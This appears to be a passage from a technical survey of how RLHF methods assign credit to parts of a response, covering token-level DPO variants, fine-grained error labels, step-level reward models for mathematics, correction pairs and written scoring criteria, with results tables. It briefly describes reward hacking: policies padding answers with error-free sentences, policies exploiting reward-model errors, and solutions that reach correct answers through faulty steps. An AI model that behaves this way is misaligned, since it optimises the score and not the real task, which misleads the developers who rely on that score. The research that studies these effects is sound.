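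Collecting new data during training doesn't remove these limits. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that outcome labels are almost as good as step rewards under a related coverage condition. But they constructed two-step problems in which the number of outcome labels needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward, while the number of step rewards needed grows only with about the square of the number of features. In the worst case, an algorithm that fits a reward model first and then explores with it, as RLHF does when new labels arrive in rounds, may never collect the data that would correct the model.

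### Better scores and correct credit

The TokenRatio paper compares several of these methods by training Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on versions of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with AI labels, and testing them on six benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. The table shows average scores.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55.59 | 63.82 |
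| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 |
| BPO | 58.29 | 65.72 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.66 | 66.82 |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 70.38 |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 70.50 |

TBPO beat DPO by about 1.5 points on Mistral and 4 on Llama. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral scored 39.34 with TBPO-Q and 34.87 with DPO. BPO applies the same family of loss functions to whole responses, and its lower scores suggest that the token-level part of TBPO contributed to the gain. The evidence for the earlier methods is weaker. On Mistral, TIS-DPO's lead over DPO is well within the margin of error, and TDPO did worse than DPO.

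These six benchmarks have known answers, so the scores don't depend on an AI judge. Nguyen and colleagues did use AI judges to compare conversations and summaries. On 200 prompts from HH-RLHF, both judges favoured TBPO's responses after an adjustment for length, and those responses were shorter than the other methods' responses. But the judges assessed finished responses, and nobody in these experiments marked which words had made a response better or worse, so a higher score doesn't show that TBPO gave credit to the right words.

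A method could raise scores without assigning credit correctly, for example by limiting how much training changes the model on uncertain tokens. If the method weights tokens, a developer could test for this by shuffling the weights within each response and training again. If the scores stayed the same, the gain would not depend on which tokens received which weights.

Rafailov and colleagues' altered summaries test credit assignment more directly, but the researchers chose the errors themselves. A stronger test would use responses in which people had marked the faults, hide the marks from the method, and check how often it gave the marked words less credit than the rest. Any method that flags improbable words will catch a $250,000 salary for an entry-level job, so the test would also need a simple baseline, such as how improbable each word was under the starting model.

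## What do labels on parts of a response add, and what do they cost?

A developer can ask annotators to mark which words mattered instead of inferring it. An annotator might highlight a false sentence, find the first wrong step in a calculation, rewrite a faulty passage or explain what is wrong with it. These labels take time to produce, and each kind has to be used differently in training.

### Errors marked by type

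Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked annotators to highlight errors in answers that a small language model had written from Wikipedia passages. For each of about 3,350 questions, an annotator read one answer and highlighted text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and text that was false or unsupported by the passages. The annotator also marked any passage sentences with information the answer had missed, and rewrote the answer to fix all these faults.

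The researchers trained three reward models on these labels. One judges the relevance of every sub-sentence, another judges the accuracy of every sentence, and the third scores the completeness of the whole answer. The relevance and accuracy models return +1 if they find no error and −1 if they find one. During training, each score arrives at the last token of the text it covers:

reward at token t = Σ (weight × score) for all text units ending at t − β log[π(token | text so far) / π₀(token | text so far)]

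The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for accuracy and 0.3 for completeness. In the paper's example, a user asks whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The first sentence of the answer, that it takes longer, is relevant but false, so it earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The second sentence, that water boils at a lower temperature there, is relevant and true, so it earns 0.3 + 0.5, plus 0.3 for the completeness of the whole answer, for a total of 1.1. An ordinary reward model gives the answer a single score of −0.35 at its last token, which is in the true sentence.

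Annotators compared the resulting policy's answers to 200 test questions with those of a policy trained on whole-response comparisons. They preferred the resulting policy's answer 61 times (30.5%) and the other policy's 49 times (24.5%), a gap that chance could easily produce. The advantage in completeness was clearer, at 39 wins to 19. Annotators also found fewer false and irrelevant passages in the resulting policy's answers, whereas training on whole-response comparisons had made irrelevance and repetition worse.

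Marking and rewriting one answer took annotators about six minutes, about as long as comparing all six pairs among four answers to a question. But the comparisons were hard to learn from. A reward model trained on 14,981 of them predicted annotators' choices only 57.2% of the time. The completeness model, trained on pairs made from the rewritten answers, ranked 70.9% of its own test pairs correctly.

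Separate reward models let a developer adjust the balance between qualities. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, answers became almost a third shorter, but also less accurate and less complete. When they removed the relevance model, answers became 76% longer because the policy copied large parts of the passages. Every error-free sentence adds reward, so the policy pads its answers unless something prevents it.

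Part of the benefit can come from the timing of the reward rather than from extra information. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to avoid toxic language, using an existing classifier and no new labels. They rewarded one version with the classifier's score for the finished text and another with the change in score after each sentence. If toxicity rises from 0 to 0.1 after the first sentence, reaches 0.7 after the second and stays there after the third, the sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.6 and 0. These add up to the whole-text score apart from a constant, so this is an example of potential-based shaping. Toxicity was 0.192 before training and fell to 0.081 with sentence rewards, compared with 0.130 with the whole-text reward.

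### Steps in a solution

Mathematical solutions divide naturally into steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find the first major mistake in each of a model's solutions to school word problems. They defined this as an incorrect statement, or a move that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before it count as correct and the rest as incorrect, so a single mark labels every step.

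Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected far more labels on harder problems. Annotators rated steps as positive, neutral or negative, and in most of the data stopped at the first negative one. The resulting reward model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. If the probabilities for four steps are 0.98, 0.95, 0.20 and 0.90, the solution scores 0.17, and the low third value shows where the error is.

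| | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | GSM8K, school word problems | MATH, harder problems |
| Solutions with step labels | 1,560 | about 75,000 |
| Step labels | 9,856 | about 800,000 |
| Solutions labelled only by final answer | 96 per problem, about 680,000 in all | 100 per problem |

The two studies seem to disagree about how much step labels help. Uesato and colleagues used reward models to choose among 96 solutions to each problem. The chosen answer was wrong 14.1% of the time with a model trained on step labels and 14.8% with one trained on final answers, so step labels hardly helped. Lightman and colleagues tested their models on recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question. The model trained on step labels chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the one trained on final answers and 61.3%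 for a majority vote.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the number of labels. In a controlled experiment, they trained small reward models on identical solutions, which their large step-trained model labelled in place of annotators. The models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size, but a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues had made. The difficulty of the problems may matter too. If a model gets most problems wrong, marking another solution as wrong adds little information, but marking where its first mistake occurs is still informative.

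Uesato and colleagues did find a difference in reasoning. Among solutions with the right final answer, 19.8% contained a faulty step when they trained the policy only on final answers, compared with 11.4% when they trained it to imitate human solutions. In one example, the model wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and still reached the correct number of face masks. Selecting solutions with a reward model reduced such errors, even when the reward model was trained on final answers. That reward model's predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels only 77%. It had apparently learned to check the reasoning because that was easier than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not happen outside mathematics, because bad steps in other domains can help to produce a highly rated result.

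Neither study compared step labels with people's preferences between whole responses. Their outcome labels came mainly from a program that checked the final answer, which took no annotator time. When no program can do this, as with a legal analysis, someone has to read the argument to judge it. Lightman and colleagues point out that judging such a solution amounts to looking for its first mistake, so marking the mistake should take little extra work.

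By 2026, researchers were getting many of their step labels without annotators. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes methods that estimate labels from outcomes or obtain them from formal verification tools. Its own method needs no step labels because a program checks whether each operation produces the kind of output it should. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), most work on step labels still concerns formal reasoning, where logic can settle whether a step is correct. If a model searches for documents as it reasons, a checker must also decide whether the retrieved passages support each step. *BioPRM* (2026) labels steps in biology lab protocols with a type of error as well as a verdict.

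*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that reward models trained on step labels typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy can learn to exploit these reward models' errors, a problem they share with whole-response reward models. Jia and colleagues suggest that, when data coverage is good, any advantage step labels still have over outcome labels comes from limitations of the training algorithms.

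Developers can also label only some of the steps. *The Critical Horizon* defines an intermediate arrangement with a label at every k-th step. If each label covers all the steps since the previous one, three labels on a 12-step solution narrow the location of the first mistake to a group of four steps.

### Corrections and rewrites

An annotator who corrects a faulty passage creates a training pair directly, with the corrected response preferred to the original. The two versions share most of their words, so the changes show where the fault was, and a developer can give the changed words extra weight. *RLHF-V* (2023) used fine-grained corrections from people to train models that handle images as well as text.

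Writing a correction takes more effort than pointing out a fault. Lightman and colleagues at first let annotators write their own step if all the model's suggestions were wrong. Progress on these solutions was often frustratingly slow after that, and the researchers dropped the format after about 5% of the dataset.

CH-Wang and colleagues had people mark and explain faults but left the rewriting to a language model. GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers, and Llama 3.1 8B answered each question twice. Four annotators read the pairs, highlighted what they liked and disliked, and ticked reasons from a list, such as repetition or crediting the wrong source. They also chose the better response in each pair.

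The dataset contains 277 annotated responses, with 1,303 disliked spans and 145 liked ones. Llama received each response with the annotator's marks and reasons, and produced a series of complete versions, fixing one more disliked span in each, from the beginning of the response to the end. A response with five disliked spans therefore gives five training pairs, in which each version is preferred to the one before. The researchers used edit distance to find series in which a step had changed more than one place, and regenerated them.

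Annotators took 455 seconds to mark and compare a pair of responses, and 419 seconds to compare a pair without marking it. The extra 36 seconds cost about 31 cents at $31 an hour. Annotators marked about ten spans and ticked about 40 reasons per pair, so each span added about 3.5 seconds. Marking could only have added so little time if it mostly recorded thinking that the comparison already required, which is CH-Wang and colleagues' explanation. Wu and colleagues' annotators needed much longer per answer, but they also had to find missing information and write a correction.

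CH-Wang and colleagues trained Llama on several kinds of pair and had people compare the resulting models. They summarised the results as Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, the chance that people prefer its response is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a different scale. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 100 gives 64% and a gap of 400 gives 91%.

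| Training | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1383 | 1355 |
| Imitation of the fully rewritten responses | 0 | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Only the first fault fixed | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| All faults fixed at once | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| One fault fixed at a time, sample of pairs | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| One fault fixed at a time, all pairs | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

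The best model led the one trained on ordinary comparisons by 169 points, so people would prefer its response about 73% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 4 to 247 points (51% to 81%), because the human test had only 263 comparisons on 40 prompts. Spread evenly over the 21 pairings of seven models, that is about 12 or 13 comparisons each. The AI judge made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts and put the lead at 253 points.

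The table gives little support for fixing one fault at a time. Pairs that contrast the original response with its final version did almost as well, and the 22-point difference is not statistically significant. Using all 1,303 pairs instead of 277 also made little difference, so the protocol's tenfold yield of pairs per annotated item greatly overstates its value. The location of the edits may matter more, since pairs that fixed only the first fault did worse than an equal number of pairs taken from throughout the responses. This difference was clear in the AI judge's assessments.

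The comparison with ordinary pairs isn't entirely like for like, because CH-Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the other models on the rewritten responses, but not the model trained on ordinary comparisons. This fine-tuning didn't improve the ratings by itself, but it may have made the later training more effective. The paper also reports 277 ordinary pairs, which is puzzling because 277 responses judged two at a time would supply only about 139 comparisons.

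The experiment also can't show how much of the gain came from the annotators, because the rewriting model saw the source document and could add its own ideas. In one example, an answer about a restaurant review noted that the reviewer had complained of too few toppings on the nachos, and the rewrite added an explanation of why each chip should be well covered. The rewriter was Llama, the same model that the researchers were training, so a stronger model's knowledge can't explain the gain. But Llama might also have improved its answers if someone had just asked it to revise them, or had highlighted passages at random. CH-Wang and colleagues have not yet tried marks made by a language model, and don't know whether the method would improve today's best models, which have far more than 8 billion parameters.

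### Why near-identical pairs can make DPO fail

Pairs that differ in only a few words isolate a fault well, but they can destabilise training. When CH-Wang and colleagues used DPO on their one-edit pairs, training sometimes collapsed. They point to what Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response becomes less likely even as the loss falls.

This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. If training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 and that of the rejected one by 10, the gap grows by 8. With β at 0.1, the implied score gap grows by 0.8, the same as if the preferred response's log-probability had risen by 8 and the other's had not changed. The lost probability goes to other responses, which annotators may never have judged.

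Similar responses increase the risk, because language models represent words with similar uses by similar vectors. Suppose a correction changes "the far side of the Moon is always dark" to "sometimes dark". In a simple model, each word has a position on a single scale, and its logit is that position multiplied by the model's internal state. To favour "sometimes" over "always", training lowers the state by 2 in this example.

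| Next word | Position | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always (rejected) | 1 | 50% | −2 | 7% |
| sometimes (preferred) | 0.4 | 40% | −0.8 | 18% |
| never | −1 | 10% | +2 | 75% |

The loss falls because "sometimes" has become more likely relative to "always". But the probability of "sometimes" has more than halved, and the model now usually writes a different falsehood. Real models have thousands of dimensions and learn from many pairs at once, which can reduce this effect, but an update can still shift probability in this way.

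CH-Wang and colleagues also tried three losses designed for pairs of similar responses. One, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty if the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the starting model. Another, APO-down, did best on validation data for every kind of rewritten pair, while DPO did best for ordinary comparisons. The researchers consider it an open question how to train on revisions. A revision doesn't show how much a response has improved, and an intermediate version could be worse than the original if its parts no longer fit together.

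### Agreement about where the fault is

All four of CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators judged the same 100 items. Fleiss' kappa for choosing the better response was 0.47, equivalent to about 73% agreement. There was almost no agreement on which exact spans to mark or on the reasons for marking them.

CH-Wang and colleagues don't treat this disagreement as noise, because the guidelines never asked annotators to mark every fault and the researchers expect that each annotator would accept many of the others' marks. If a response has ten real faults and two people each mark five at random, they will have only 2.5 in common on average. Exact matching can also understate agreement. The average highlight covered about 80 words, so two annotators could object to the same sentence but start or stop in different places.

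However, careless marking would also produce almost no agreement. A developer could tell the two explanations apart by showing annotators each other's marks, mixed with random ones, and asking which they accept. Without such a test, the claim that most of the marks are valid remains an assumption.

Wu and colleagues also found that pairs of annotators who marked 300 answers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. The annotators agreed much more often on whether a given sentence or sub-sentence contained an error.

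| Judgement | Agreement | Share with the fault | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-sentence is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | 83% | 48% | 0.66 |
| Sentence is false or unsupported | 92% | 32% | 0.82 |
| Answer is incomplete | 85% | 75% | 0.60 |

These kappas are estimates based on how common each fault was in the collected labels. The kappa for false sentences may be too high, because the training data left out sentences with only a relevance error. All three are still above the 0.47 for CH-Wang and colleagues' overall choice. Wu and colleagues' annotators had an easier task, since they could see a reference answer and check facts against a few passages. CH-Wang and colleagues' list of reasons includes whether a paragraph "lacks depth", which is more a matter of taste.

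Evaluators of machine translation often mark each error, grade its severity and add up the penalties. In a study cited by Zhao and colleagues, marking errors produced less agreement than comparing translations side by side.

People can disagree even about whether the steps in school mathematics are correct. Uesato and colleagues had two raters check solutions with correct final answers. For the model trained to imitate human solutions, at least one rater found a faulty step in 18.0% of solutions, but both did in only 4.8%, which gives a kappa of about 0.35.

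The harm from a missed error depends on how the developer uses the labels. Wu and colleagues' reward models learn to treat unmarked sentences as free of errors, so a missed error becomes a wrong label. In CH-Wang and colleagues' pairs, unmarked text mostly appears in both versions and largely cancels out, so the model learns little about a missed error. A mistaken mark does harm in either method because it teaches the model to avoid text that was fine.

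### Written scoring criteria

Written criteria separate a judgement by the qualities of a response instead of by its parts. A criterion such as "makes no false claims" would lower the score of the answer about the Moon even if that answer won its comparison, but it wouldn't identify the false sentence.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, had language models write the criteria from the prompt alone, before any response existed. GPT-5 produced a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. Another model wrote short programs to check strict requirements, such as a word limit or a required phrase. To score a response, a language model judges each criterion as met, partly met or not met, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. It also gives the response an overall mark out of 10, which the researchers divide by 10:

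criteria score = Σ (weight × verdict) / Σ weights

reward = (criteria score + share of program checks passed + α × overall mark) / (2 + α)

Suppose three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a response meets the first, partly meets the second and fails the third. Its criteria score is (3 + 1 + 0) / 6 = 0.67. If it also passes one of two program checks (0.5) and gets 8 out of 10 overall (0.8), its reward with α at 1 is (0.67 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.66. For prompts without strict requirements, the reward is the weighted average of the criteria score and the overall mark. Weng and colleagues included the overall mark because separate criteria may not measure how well the parts of a response work together.

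They tested whether this reward could identify the better response on two benchmarks, and compared it with the same language model judging unaided and with Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on preferences.

| Judge | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, unaided → with the combined reward | 66.3 → 78.1 | 80.0 → 86.8 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, unaided → with the combined reward | 80.0 → 85.1 | 87.5 → 91.1 |
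| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 84.1 | 92.8 |

The smaller judge improved most at checking precise instructions, where its score rose from 34.4 to 53.8. Its score on factual accuracy rose only from 61.5 to 67.7. A list of criteria helps a judge decide what to check, but doesn't supply the facts needed to check it.

Weng and colleagues then used the reward to train four policies on 13,000 prompts, with no human labels. Average scores on five benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points. The main results compare each policy with itself before training, so they don't show whether human comparisons would have worked as well. AI judges score the benchmarks for writing and general conversation, so part of the gain may reflect preferences that the judges share with the models that supplied the reward.

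Criteria written in advance can also miss faults that nobody foresaw. Someone listing what a good answer about the Moon's rotation needs might not think of the far side. According to Weng and colleagues, a related method called OpenRS bases its criteria on the pair of responses being compared, so they can address the actual faults, but it has to write new criteria for every pair. Annotators' marks could help with criteria written in advance. CH-Wang and colleagues drew their list of reasons from a pilot study in which three people highlighted parts of 100 responses and explained each mark in their own words.
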